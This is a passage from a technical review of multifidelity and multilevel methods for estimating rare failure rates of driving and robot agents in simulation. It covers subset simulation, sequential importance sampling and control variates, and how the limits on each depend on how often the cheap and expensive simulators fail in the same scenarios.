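When the two sets are the failures of a cheap and an expensive simulator, the numerator of the fraction is the cheap simulator's precision and the denominator is its recall. Suppose the agent fails in the cheap simulator with probability 0.00005, a tenth of those failures also occur in the expensive simulator, and half of the expensive simulator's failures also occur in the cheap one. Without the denominator, the estimate is 0.00005 × 0.1 = 0.000005. Dividing by the recall of 0.5 gives the correct probability of failure in the expensive simulator,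 0.00001. With nested sets, every denominator equals 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary subset simulation.

Each denominator, the share of F_ℓ that lies in F_(ℓ−1), needs its own chains, which roughly doubles the work. Estimating it requires a fair sample of F_ℓ, but the only seeds available come from the overlap between the two sets. The chains must first move into the rest of F_ℓ, so the tester discards their early scenarios (the burn-in). If the burn-in is too short, the denominator tends to be too high, which lowers the estimate of p. If the missed failures form a separate region that small changes cannot reach, the chains will never find it, and the estimated denominator may be 1, falsely suggesting that no failures were missed.

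Ullmann and Papaioannou tested the correction on a diffusion problem with 150 random inputs, a failure probability of about 0.00016 and meshes of 4 to 512 elements. They repeated each estimate 500 times. Without burn-in, the estimates differed clearly from those of ordinary subset simulation on the finest mesh. Discarding the first 10 scenarios of each chain made the two agree, but only when each level kept a quarter of its scenarios instead of a tenth. With a tenth, the estimates varied more than the ordinary method's even when 100 scenarios per chain were discarded.

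It may be easier to make the sets nearly nested in the first place. Starting at 32 elements instead of 4 did this without any burn-in, but gave up the runs that needed the least computation. Another option was to use fewer inputs on the coarse meshes, which cannot represent rapid variations and give erratic results when these are included. The first mesh had 10 inputs, and meshes from the fifth onward had 150. When the method moves to a finer mesh, it draws the missing inputs from their nominal distribution. A driving test could similarly give the coarse simulator only the slow changes in a pedestrian's movement and add the quick ones as the time step shrinks.

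Elfverson, Scheichl and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement*, guarantee nesting by spacing the thresholds according to known error bounds. If the coarse simulator's distances are accurate to within 0.5 metres and the next one's to within 0.25, any scenario below 1 metre in the second simulator must be below 1.75 metres in the first, so a coarse threshold of 1.75 metres excludes none of these scenarios. The method also refines a scenario only if its margin is too close to the threshold to tell which side it is on. On a model of underground water flow, it reached a relative error of 25% with less than a sixtieth of the computation that standard subset simulation needed. But the bounds must hold for essentially every scenario, which Elfverson and colleagues concede may be very restrictive in practice.

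### Replacing the thresholds with a gradual weighting

Nesting matters because a threshold excludes scenarios completely. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2019), in *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation*, avoid the issue with a weighting that never reaches zero. Their intermediate distributions have the form

q(x) ∝ π(x) · Φ(−h(x)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor Φ is close to 1 for clear failures, one half at the boundary and small for safe scenarios. How small depends on σ. A scenario in which the car stops 2 metres short gets a factor of 0.16 when σ is 2 metres, and 0.00003 when σ is half a metre.

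The method moves a population of scenarios toward failure in two kinds of step. In tempering, the simulator stays the same and σ shrinks. In bridging, σ stays the same and the simulator changes gradually, through distributions proportional to

π(x) · Φ(−h_new(x)/σ)^β · Φ(−h_old(x)/σ)^(1−β),

as β rises from 0 to 1. After either kind of step, the algorithm reweights the scenarios, copies those with high weights, drops those with low ones, and runs short Markov chains to spread the copies out. What enters is a sample from the old distribution. What leaves is a sample from the new one and an average weight, which estimates the ratio of the two distributions' normalizing constants. The product of these averages, with a last factor that replaces Φ with the finest simulator's actual verdicts, estimates p.

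To decide when to move to a more accurate simulator, the algorithm runs a tenth of the scenarios in the next one and calculates the weights they would get after a switch. If the weights vary little, the two simulators still agree well enough, and the algorithm continues tempering on the current one. Otherwise it bridges to the next simulator.

This formula needs no denominators because every distribution gives every possible scenario some probability, but that probability can be too small to matter. If the expensive simulator shows a collision where the cheap one shows the car stopping 10 metres short, the factor at σ = 2 metres is about 3 in 10 million. A population of 1,000 scenarios will almost certainly contain none of that kind when the method switches simulators.

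### How much the steps saved

The savings below are for the multilevel version of each method against the same method on the finest mesh alone.

| Method | Test | Failure probability | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel subset simulation | Time for a particle to escape through porous rock | about 1 in a million | 31% |
| Multilevel subset simulation, fewer inputs on coarse meshes | Outflow from porous rock, 1,024 inputs | about 1 in a million | 48% |
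| Multilevel sequential importance sampling | Diffusion | about 1.5 in 10,000 | 61% |
| Multilevel sequential importance sampling | Time for a particle to escape through porous rock | about 5 in 10 million | 61% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines differ. Wagner and colleagues compared the two methods directly on the diffusion and particle problems. Sequential importance sampling reached the same accuracy with less computation on both problems when its Markov chains drew candidates from a distribution fitted to the current population. When the chains made small random changes instead, as is more usual, it needed less computation only on the particle problem.

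All of these tests refine a mesh, which gives a series of closely related models that need very different amounts of computation. By Wagner and colleagues' formula, a run on the finest mesh in the particle problem takes about 1,000 times as much computation as one on the coarsest. Someone testing an agent may have just two simulators that differ in kind, one with simulated sensors and one without. Wagner and colleagues expect bridging to work for such pairs too, but their experiments do not include one. A more serious limit is how much computation the second simulator can save. In the driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared, moving every run to the less demanding one would save at most 75%.

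### Agents that only pass or fail

These methods also depend on the margin. If a test reports only whether the agent passed, and p is 0.00001, a first batch of 1,000 nominal runs will almost certainly all pass and receive the same score. No threshold can then separate the best tenth from the rest, and shrinking σ changes every weight equally. The tester has to keep running plain Monte Carlo until a failure occurs.

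For a robot or a car, the simulator's state usually provides a margin, but the margin is useful only if scenarios with smaller margins are closer to failure. If a car nearly always stops 3 metres from the pedestrian, and hits one only when its vision system fails to detect the person, the distance doesn't show how close the car came to a detection failure. The scenarios with the smallest margins may be ones in which the car passes close by under full control, and each step will concentrate the search further on those. With a language model, a grader that only labels answers harmful or harmless provides no margin, but one that returns a graded score might, if the search can reach harmful answers through answers with middling scores.

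Randomness during the run can also move scenarios in and out of a set, even when the simulator stays the same. The methods treat the margin as a function of the scenario, but an agent that acts randomly can collide in one run of a scenario and stop safely in the next. Making the random seed part of the scenario gives each scenario a fixed margin, but a small change to the seed usually produces an unrelated run, so taking small steps no longer helps.

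Multi-fidelity reinforcement learning also moves between simulators, but only to search for failures. It trains an adversary that controls the disturbances, such as when the pedestrian steps out, and rewards it when the agent fails. The adversary practises in the low-fidelity simulator and counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. Where the count is high enough, training in the high-fidelity simulator starts from what the adversary has learned. In two-way versions, the high-fidelity results also correct the model used at the low-fidelity level. The method can reduce the number of high-fidelity runs needed to find a failure. Like other searches, it doesn't give a failure rate by itself. To estimate p, the tester would have to make the adversary choose actions at random with known probabilities and use it as a proposal distribution.

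## Using a cheap simulator's results as a correction term

Importance sampling and the stepwise methods require the tester to choose which scenarios the agent faces. The tester can't do this on public roads, where the car meets whatever traffic is there, but a cheap simulator can still make the results more precise. The tester recreates each real drive in simulation, checks whether those scenarios were easier or harder than average, and adjusts the real result to account for the difference. This is the control variate from the first section. It works best for quantities that vary from run to run, such as the closest distance to another car, and much less well for rare failures.

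### The estimator and its best coefficient

Let F be the result of an expensive run, either a pass/fail verdict or a measurement, and let G be the result of a cheap run of the same scenario. The tester runs n scenarios in both simulators and k further scenarios in the cheap one only. The estimate of the expensive simulator's average is

F̄ − β(Ḡ_n − Ḡ_k),

where F̄ and Ḡ_n are averages over the n pairs, and Ḡ_k is the average over the k extra runs. Suppose the closest distance averages 11 metres in the real drives, 12 metres in their simulated copies and 10 metres in the extra simulations. The real drives were evidently easier than usual, and with β = 0.9 the estimate falls to 11 − 0.9 × 2 = 9.2 metres.

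The extra runs are independent of the pairs, so the variance of the estimate is

(1/n)[Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] + (1/k) β² Var(G).

This is a quadratic in β, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient:

β = (k/(k + n)) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G).

The ratio Cov(F, G)/Var(G) is the slope of the line that best predicts F from G. The factor k/(k + n) reduces it slightly because Ḡ_k has some random error of its own. Substituting this β into the variance gives

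(1/n)(1 − (k/(k + n))ρ²) Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Plain Monte Carlo has a variance of Var(F)/n, so the bracket shows what fraction remains. Because the correlation enters as a square, a moderate one helps little. With unlimited cheap runs, a correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, 0.9 removes 81% and 0.99 removes 98%. Nine extra cheap runs per pair achieve nine tenths of each reduction.

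The cheap simulator's errors cause no bias, because the difference Ḡ_n − Ḡ_k averages to zero. Chaudhuri and Willcox stress that a cheap model can be strongly correlated with the expensive one and still make large errors. However, the paired and extra scenarios must come from the same distribution. If a company records mostly difficult drives and simulates ordinary ones, the difference no longer averages to zero, and the estimate is biased.

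Calculating β from the same n pairs used in the estimate also introduces a small bias. According to *Sim2Val*, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias is usually negligible. The tester can remove it by choosing β from separate data, such as an earlier agent's runs.

*Sim2Val*'s confidence intervals can be too narrow when there are few pairs of simulator and real results. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested the intervals on artificial data with a known mean and 100 pairs. As they added more simulator results, the intervals missed the true mean more often than they should have, except at the highest confidence levels. The interval's width depends on a variance estimated from the pairs, and with so few pairs that estimate can be too small.

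Badithela and colleagues instead fix β at 1 and use intervals that are valid for any number of runs, as long as the scores have known limits. But with β fixed, a poor simulator can make the estimate worse. In one of their robot tests, real and simulated scores had a correlation of −0.05, and their difference had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores alone. Extra simulations could not help in that case. A well-chosen β would have been close to zero, which gives plain Monte Carlo.

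### Dividing a budget between the two simulators

Extra cheap runs use up resources too. Let w be the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of an expensive one. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe multifidelity Monte Carlo, which chooses n and k to minimize the variance for a fixed budget. For two models with a positive correlation, the best number of cheap runs per expensive run, counting those in the pairs, is

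(n + k)/n = ρ/√(w(1 − ρ²)).

With this split, the variance as a fraction of plain Monte Carlo's for the same budget is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(wρ²))².

The term √(1 − ρ²) reflects the variation the cheap simulator cannot predict, and √(wρ²) reflects the compute needed to estimate the cheap simulator's average. The table gives the resulting fraction for several cases.

| Cost of a cheap run relative to an expensive one | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
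|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 125% | 78% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| 1/1,000 | 78% | 22% | 3% |

When the two simulators' results have a correlation of 0.5, a fast simulator with almost no run time saves only about a quarter of the compute budget. One that takes a quarter as long to run as the slow simulator makes the estimate worse than using the slow simulator alone. The method breaks even when ρ = 2√w/(1 + w), where ρ is the correlation and w is the fast simulator's run time divided by the slow one's. For Sorokin and colleagues' driving simulators, the correlation must exceed 0.96 at the lowest speed-up, 1.8 times, and 0.8 at the highest, 4 times. The tester also has to know the correlation before dividing the budget, which usually takes pilot runs in both simulators.

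When a tester uses several cheap models, the value of each depends on what the others contribute. Suppose the tester has a simulator with a correlation of 0.9 and a relative cost of 1/100. Adding a neural network with a correlation of 0.8 and a relative cost of 1/10,000 lowers the remaining variance from 28% to 24%. Most of the cheap runs then use the network, and the tester uses the simulator's results to correct the network's.

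### Multilevel Monte Carlo

A tester with a whole series of simulators can also correct each one with the next. In *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (2013), Giles sets out the standard way to do this. Let P_0 be the result in the coarsest simulator and P_L the result in the finest. Then

E[P_L] = E[P_0] + E[P_1 − P_0] + … + E[P_L − P_(L−1)].

This is called a telescoping sum because everything except E[P_L] cancels. The tester estimates each term from its own set of runs. The coarsest term needs many runs, but they take little computation. Each later term is the average difference between neighbouring simulators, and it needs few runs if the two usually give similar results. With two simulators, this method is the control variate with β fixed at 1.

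If a sample of term ℓ has variance V_ℓ and takes C_ℓ units of compute, the best number of samples is proportional to √(V_ℓ/C_ℓ). Suppose a run takes 1, 10 or 100 units in three simulators, and the tester wants to estimate the average closest distance with a standard error of 0.1 metres. The distance has a variance of 4 square metres, and the differences between neighbouring simulators have variances of 0.16 and 0.04. The tester then needs 1,085 runs of the coarsest simulator, 66 pairs at the next level and 11 pairs that include the finest. These take about 3,000 units in total, compared with 40,000 for 400 runs of the finest simulator alone. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for applications in finance* (2012) also finds the biggest reductions in compute where the coarsest approximation takes much less compute than the finest.

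The method works less well when results are pass/fail. The difference between two verdicts is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so for rare failures its variance is roughly the probability of disagreement. If the two simulators disagree more often than the agent fails, the difference has a higher variance than the expensive simulator's verdict. Refining the simulator also reduces the variance more slowly for pass/fail results. For a simple time-stepping scheme, Giles shows that the variance of the difference is proportional to the time step for smooth results, but only to its square root for pass/fail ones. Making the steps 16 times shorter therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 16 in the smooth case, but only 4 in the pass/fail case.

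One remedy is splitting, in which the tester simulates several random continuations from just before the end of a run and averages their yes-or-no results into a fraction that changes more gradually. Giles developed this for financial contracts that pay out according to a price on a fixed date. A collision can happen at any moment, so a driving test would need another rule for when to split.

In *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control*, Wang, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) combine different time steps and different models in one estimate of a safety probability. They keep the telescoping structure but give each level an adjustable coefficient, as in multifidelity Monte Carlo. They test the method on a system with five randomly drifting variables that is safe as long as none of them falls below zero. The simplest model simulates one variable, and each later model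 adds another until all five are included. With the same amount of computation, their estimate had a smaller error than plain Monte Carlo, subset simulation or versions that varied only the time step or only the model.

That comparison assumes costs of 1 to 1,000 units per run rather than measuring them. With these settings, the system also becomes unsafe in more than half of its runs, so the failures are far from rare. The experiment therefore supports combining models and time steps, but provides little evidence of how the method would perform at p = 0.00001.

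### Pairing real drives with simulated ones

The most striking savings so far come from real driving data. *Sim2Val*, by researchers at NVIDIA, selected separate events from recordings of road tests, such as passing through an intersection or driving around a curve. A neural reconstruction simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording and could generate new camera views if the simulated car left the original path. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the driving software control the car for eight seconds. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre, both on the road and in simulation.

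For intersections, the study used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the control variate cut the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%. Real drives alone would have needed 138/(1 − 0.829) = 807 runs for the same precision. The other three combinations of event and measurement gave reductions of 69.5% to 81.7%. At a correlation of 0.995, the formula allows a reduction of 99%. More simulations would have brought the result considerably closer to that limit, because most of the remaining variance came from having fewer than six extra simulations per pair.

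Where the raw correlation is lower, *Sim2Val* trains a small neural network, called a metric correlator function, to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scenario. The network's prediction replaces G in the estimator. Pairs used for training cannot also go into the estimate, so the network helps only if the improvement in correlation outweighs the loss of data. *Sim2Val* didn't use the network for the road tests because their correlations already exceeded 0.9.

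The network helped more in a test on nuPlan, a driving dataset and simulator. Other road users followed fixed paths in the cheap simulations and reacted to the car in the expensive ones. With 565 pairs and 1,320 extra cheap runs at intersections, the variance fell by up to 22% without the network and up to 35% with it. Training the network on other kinds of scene also raised the correlation, without using up any intersection pairs.

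The gain was much smaller for a four-legged robot following speed commands. Simulated and real tracking errors had a correlation of only 0.07, which the network raised to 0.62. But training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to roughly a dozen more real runs. *Sim2Val* reports a benefit of 38% more real tests, but that figure compares 200 runs with the 145 pairs needed for estimation and leaves out the 50 used for training.

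The reduction in required pairs from 807 to 138 does not carry over to collision rates. The road-test metrics are averages of continuous quantities, and much of their variation probably comes from the scene, since any car will record a large distance at an empty intersection. Failure verdicts usually correlate less, because two simulators can agree closely on distances and still disagree about which runs end in a crash. The researchers set aside tail metrics, which describe rare and extreme outcomes, as critical for validation but outside the focus of their work.

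A tester who can choose the scenarios can combine control variates with importance sampling, and Chaudhuri and Willcox list several methods that do so. The tester draws both the pairs and the extra runs of the cheap simulator from a proposal distribution, then applies the same correction to the weighted verdicts. The pairs then contain enough failures to estimate a correlation.

### What pairing demands in practice

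A pair is informative only if both runs face the same situation. For a robot arm, Badithela and colleagues used software to build 3D models of around 120 objects from single photographs, then scaled the models to the objects' real size. They also matched the robot's position, both cameras, the control frequency and the table's texture, and tuned the simulated lighting until the control policy performed as well as possible.

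The randomness within a run also has to match, which can matter even more for rare failures. In the earlier example, the agent fails only in one type of scenario, which makes up 0.1% of nominal driving, and then only 1% of the time. If a tester runs each scenario twice in the same simulator with independent random numbers, the two verdicts have a correlation of 0.01, compared with 1 if both runs use the same random numbers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues prove that their method has higher variance than plain Monte Carlo if the runs being compared don't share their randomness.

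Two versions of a simulator with different time steps can share random numbers if the coarse version adds up the fine version's random movements over each of its longer steps. A physical robot has no random seed for friction or lighting, so Badithela and colleagues could only give the control policy the same seed in simulation and on the real robot. They therefore ran 20 simulations for each real starting point, beginning at slightly different positions within a 2-centimetre square around it, and averaged the scores. In the driving example, averaging many runs of the cheap simulator per scenario would raise the correlation from 0.01 to 0.1, which would still remove only 1% of the variance.

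The two simulators should also define failure in similar ways, because a mismatch can lower the correlation between their results. Badithela and colleagues, for example, scored real attempts at grasping and placing an object on a five-point scale and simulated ones on a three-point scale. Such a mismatch causes no bias if every cheap run is scored on the same scale. When estimating a failure probability, the relevant correlation is between the two simulators' pass/fail results. If one driving simulator counts any contact as a crash and the other counts only impacts above a certain speed, their results will differ for slower impacts even when the cars move identically.

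In the robot experiments, which used 60 paired trials, the correlations were about 0.7 and 0.6 for two control policies, which needed over 25% and 20% fewer real trials, respectively. But the extra simulations used objects from other collections, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. For one policy, simulated scores averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If that gap is due to the choice of objects rather than chance, it lowers the estimate of real performance by about 0.05.

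### When runs cannot be paired

Sometimes nobody can recreate the real scenario in a simulator. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) studied a robot stacking blocks whose exact positions were unknown. They trained a network on 5,000 simulated attempts and then 100 real ones to predict success from a photograph of the starting arrangement. They also photographed 200 more arrangements without running the robot, and used the network's predictions for those photographs in place of the extra simulator runs.

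The estimate is unbiased as long as the network never trains on the real results it corrects. To avoid wasting data, Luo and colleagues divide the real results into groups and correct each group with a network trained on the others. The training data can come from almost anywhere, including earlier versions of the agent. In a driving test, they used 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions and 200 from the current one, which cut the variance by 38.4%. When they used results from the United States to help evaluate the same driving software in Germany, the variance fell by 15% to 20%.

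These tests also concern average performance, and Luo and colleagues leave tail-risk metrics to future work. Rare failures are especially hard to predict for a network that sees only the starting scenario. In the example where the agent fails in 1% of the dangerous scenarios, even a perfect network could predict only that 1% chance, not which runs would fail. Its correlation with the verdicts could not exceed 0.1, so it could remove at most 1% of the variance.

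## How closely the simulators must agree about failures

Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that a control variate for a failure rate needs a strong correlation between the two simulators' pass/fail results, not just between raw outputs such as distances. For rare failures, that correlation depends almost entirely on how often the two simulators fail in the same scenarios.

### Precision times recall

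Let p and p_L be the failure probabilities in the expensive and cheap simulators, and let p_both be the probability that the agent fails in both runs of the same scenario. Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields (2024), in *Covariance-free Bi-fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis*, give the squared correlation of the two verdicts as

ρ² = (p_both − p·p_L)² / [p(1 − p) · p_L(1 − p_L)].

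The product p·p_L is the overlap that chance alone would produce. If failures are rare, it is tiny compared with any real overlap, and 1 − p and 1 − p_L are both close to 1. The formula then simplifies to

ρ² ≈ p_both²/(p·p_L) = (p_both/p_L) × (p_both/p) = precision × recall.

If cheap runs are free and unlimited, a control variate removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, which is about precision times recall when failures are rare. Cutting the variance tenfold therefore requires a product of at least 0.9, such as a precision and a recall of 0.95 each. For p = 0.00001 and a relative error of 10%, that would reduce the number of expensive runs from 10 million to 1 million, which is still far too many for most testers. If the cheap simulator catches every real failure but raises four false alarms for each one, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2, so the product is 0.2 and the tester still needs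 8 million expensive runs.

Recall cannot exceed 1, so the saving cannot be larger than the precision. For example, if 50 nominal scenarios fail in the cheap simulator and only 10 of them also fail in the expensive one, a control variate will remove roughly 20% of the variance at most. The failure rates also limit the saving. If the cheap simulator fails ten times as often as the expensive one, precision is at most 0.1, and if it fails a tenth as often, recall is at most 0.1. In both cases, the saving cannot exceed 10%. If the two simulators fail equally often, precision and recall both equal the correlation.

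A large overlap is harder to achieve when failures are rarer. Suppose the safety margins in the two simulators follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. If the worst 10% of scenarios in each simulator count as failures, 69% of the failures in one are also failures in the other. If only the worst 0.001% count, the overlap falls to 30%. The table shows the effect of different correlations between the margins at this second threshold (p = 0.00001).

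| Correlation between margins | Share of failures in common | Most variance a control variate can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 56% |
| 0.995 | 82% | 68% |
| 0.9996 | 95% | 90% |

The third row matches the correlation that Sim2Val measured between real and simulated distances at intersections. Real margins may not follow a bell curve, and two simulators might agree better in dangerous scenarios than in ordinary ones. But the general pattern fits a warning in *Reliability Analysis Combining Method* (2025) that control variates become much less effective when events are rare.

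### How little a cheap run must cost

Cheap runs are not free, and a weak correlation may not repay them. The earlier break-even condition also shows how little a cheap run must cost at a given correlation. With w again as its cost relative to an expensive run, and s = √(1 − ρ²), the condition is

s + ρ√w = 1.

Solving for w gives (1 − s)²/ρ². Since ρ² = 1 − s² = (1 − s)(1 + s), this simplifies to

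w = (1 − s)/(1 + s).

| Correlation between verdicts | Precision × recall | Break-even cost of a cheap run, relative to an expensive one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 75% |

Cheap runs reduce the total cost only if each one costs less than the figure in the last column. If a cheap run costs a quarter as much as an expensive one, the product of precision and recall must exceed 0.64.

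Pilot runs, which are usually used to estimate the correlation, are nearly useless when failures are rare. Chakroborty and colleagues explain that a pilot usually contains no failures, and one that does contain a failure greatly overestimates the failure probability. If the true probability is 0.00001, a pilot of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of including a failure. With one failure, the estimated probability is 0.001, 100 times too high.

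### What paired driving simulators show

Sorokin and colleagues provide a rare set of paired verdicts for complete driving systems. They tested Autoware Mini, which drives a research car at the University of Tartu, and FrenetiX, a motion planner used in a research vehicle at the Technical University of Munich. In one test, Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian, and it failed if it came within 1 metre of the pedestrian while still moving. In another, it had to respond to a car cutting in, and it failed if it was less than half a second from a collision. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a highway, and it failed if it came within half a metre of another vehicle or ended too far from the goal.

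The paper gives precision and recall for both failures and passes in the 592 paired scenarios. These figures and the agreement rates together determine how often each combination of verdicts occurred.

| Outcome | Driving system with 62.3% agreement | Driving system with 78.5% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs pass | 60.6% | 76.8% |
| Both runs fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Only the cheap run fails | 24.4% | 16.5% |
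| Only the expensive run fails | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Correlation between verdicts | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The first system failed in 26.1% of scenarios in the cheap simulator and 15.0% in the expensive one. If the two simulators' verdicts had been unrelated, the system would have failed in both in about 3.9% of scenarios, more than twice the actual share. For the second system, the share expected by chance was 1.2%, slightly less than the actual share. Even with unlimited runs of the cheap simulator, a control variate would remove only about 2% of the variance for the first system and 0.25% for the second.

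The paper's text conflicts with one of its footnotes on two points. In the text, the 62.3% figure is for FrenetiX and the 78.5% figure is for Autoware Mini, but the precision and recall in the footnote imply the reverse. The text also reports that the cheap simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, whereas the footnote implies more false alarms. Neither conflict changes the two correlations, because swapping the systems' names only relabels the columns and swapping misses with false alarms leaves the correlation formula unchanged.

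Some of the scenarios came from a search for failures, so the correlations would differ for nominal draws. Nominal draws would include far more scenarios that the agent passes in both simulators. If that were the only difference, the precision-times-recall rule would apply, and the correlations would be about 0.09 and 0.15. A control variate could then remove at most 2.4% of the variance. These figures are rough, because nominal driving could also contain different kinds of failure.

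Sorokin and colleagues use the cheap simulators differently, training a classifier on the paired runs to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two verdicts will agree. An evolutionary search then generates new scenarios. Those with a predicted chance of agreement above 0.8 run in the cheap simulator, and the rest run in the expensive one. The expensive simulator later rechecks any failure the cheap one reports. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search, with the same search time for every method. The "learned predictor" estimates how dangerous a scenario is and skips the expensive run when its confidence in the verdict is high.

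| Test | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | Learned predictor | Routing by predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, routing found 2.1 times as many failures as the expensive simulator alone, with 31% fewer expensive runs. It also found more kinds of failure in every test. In the cut-in test, six searches with the cheap simulator alone ran 3,675 scenarios and found no failures that the expensive simulator confirmed.

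The classifier accounts for only part of the improvement. In the highway test, routing scenarios by predicted agreement found 22% more failures than choosing a simulator at random. Random routing must therefore have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the expensive simulator alone. The search time also excludes the later rechecks. The paired training runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, and including them raises the average from 44 to 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 seconds for the learned predictor.

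Routing also missed many failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the cheap simulator, and in the expensive one 20% failed in the braking test and 16% in the highway test. A developer looking for bugs can accept those misses, since the search still found more failures overall, but they would bias an estimate of p even if the scenarios were nominal draws. A tester could correct the bias by rerunning a random tenth of the scenarios that passed in the cheap simulator and counting each failure found there ten times, but with p = 0.00001 this would take millions of reruns.

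### Why importance sampling can succeed with a low correlation

A cheap simulator with a low correlation can't be a useful control variate, but it may still be a useful proposal for importance sampling. One example is the cheap simulator that catches every real failure and raises four false alarms for each one. Both methods need expensive runs only to find out which of its failures are real. The control variate draws nominal scenarios, so only one expensive run in 20,000 uses a scenario that fails in the cheap simulator. Importance sampling can draw only those scenarios. For a relative error of 10%, the control variate needs 8 million expensive runs and importance sampling needs 400.

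Importance sampling still needs far fewer expensive runs than a control variate when precision is much worse. With a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, the squared correlation is 0.01, so a control variate reduces the number of expensive runs only from 10 million to 9.9 million, while importance sampling needs 9,900. In general, if recall is 1 and the tester can draw exactly from the cheap failures, importance sampling needs p_L times as many expensive runs as the control variate. These figures exclude the cheap runs needed to estimate p_L, and a lower recall would make importance sampling less reliable.

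Kang compared the methods in *Multifidelity rare event simulation*, using a simple function of two random inputs with a failure probability of 0.1. One low-fidelity model's pass/fail results had a correlation of 0.85 with the true results, and each run took 1/50 as much computation as a high-fidelity run. The other model had a correlation of 0.65 and took 1/1,000 as much. Every method could use as much computation as 100 high-fidelity runs, and importance sampling used half of that to build its proposal distribution. Plain Monte Carlo had a relative error of 30%.

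With the first cheap model, the control variate reduced the error to 19% and importance sampling reduced it to 6%. With the second, the control variate's error rose to 24%, but importance sampling's fell to 1.4%. Kang attributes the improvement to the larger number of cheap runs, since half the budget now covered 50,000 of them instead of 2,500.

The last figure, an error of 1.4% from 50 expensive runs, is hard to accept at face value. It requires at least 99% of draws from the proposal to be failures, with nearly equal weights, and a Gaussian mixture fitted to an inaccurate model's failures is unlikely to achieve this. The 6% result gives more credible support for the same conclusion because it requires only about 84% of draws to be failures.

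Kang also found that control variates sometimes gave negative failure probabilities, especially when failures were rarer. This can happen because the correction subtracts a multiple of the cheap simulator's failure rate from the expensive simulator's failure count, which may be zero. Importance sampling without a control variate cannot give a negative estimate, because it only adds positive weights.

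### Near misses, graded scores and shifted thresholds

If the cheap simulator reports a safety margin, the tester can use that instead of the pass/fail result. Suppose the agent collides in the cheap simulator with probability 0.00001, and half of those scenarios also end in a collision in the expensive simulator. The agent has a near miss in the cheap simulator with probability 0.00005, and a tenth of those scenarios end in a collision in the expensive simulator. All other scenarios are safe in both, so p is again 0.00001. The tester has three ways to score the cheap runs.

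| What the tester records from a cheap run | Recall | Precision | Most variance a control variate can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a collision, 0 otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 for a collision or near miss, 0 otherwise | 1 | 0.17 | 17% |
| 0.5 for a collision, 0.1 for a near miss, 0 otherwise | – | – | 30% |

The graded score saves the most because each value equals the chance of a real collision. Wrong scores would reduce the saving but cause no bias, as long as the tester sets them in advance. Sim2Val's trained network is a more elaborate version of the same idea. In this example, the graded score raises the saving only from 25% to 30%, because the margin gives limited information about which near misses are real collisions.

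Counting near misses as failures raises recall but makes the control variate worse. The squared correlation equals p_both²/(p·p_L), so if a looser threshold makes failures in the cheap simulator six times as common, shared failures must become more than √6 ≈ 2.4 times as common for the correlation to rise, and here they only double. The looser threshold is still very useful for importance sampling. A proposal restricted to the cheap simulator's collisions would miss half of p, but one that also includes near misses covers all of p and reaches a 10% error with 500 runs of the expensive simulator.

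A looser threshold can help both methods when the cheap simulator fails far too rarely, as in Cheng and Doostan's 1,000-input problem. Bringing the simulators' failure rates closer together removes one limit on the correlation, but the simulators may still fail in different scenarios.

Smoothing the expensive simulator's verdict is riskier because it changes the quantity being estimated. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe methods that replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp and adjust its width automatically. The ramp makes results vary less abruptly between simulators, but if a car that stops 10 centimetres short counts as 0.4 of a collision, the average is no longer exactly the collision rate. The tester has to keep the ramp narrow enough for the bias to be small.

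Some testers may prefer a different measure of risk, such as the buffered probability of failure, which Chaudhuri and Willcox discuss. It is the share of outcomes, counting from the worst, whose average just reaches the failure limit. It is usually at least as large as p because milder outcomes can offset the most severe ones in that average. For this measure, the simulators need to agree on how far outcomes go beyond a threshold, not only on which ones count as failures. That may be easier for simulators that produce similar distances but place the boundary differently. A regulator who has asked for a collision rate would still need an estimate of p.

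### Control variates under a proposal

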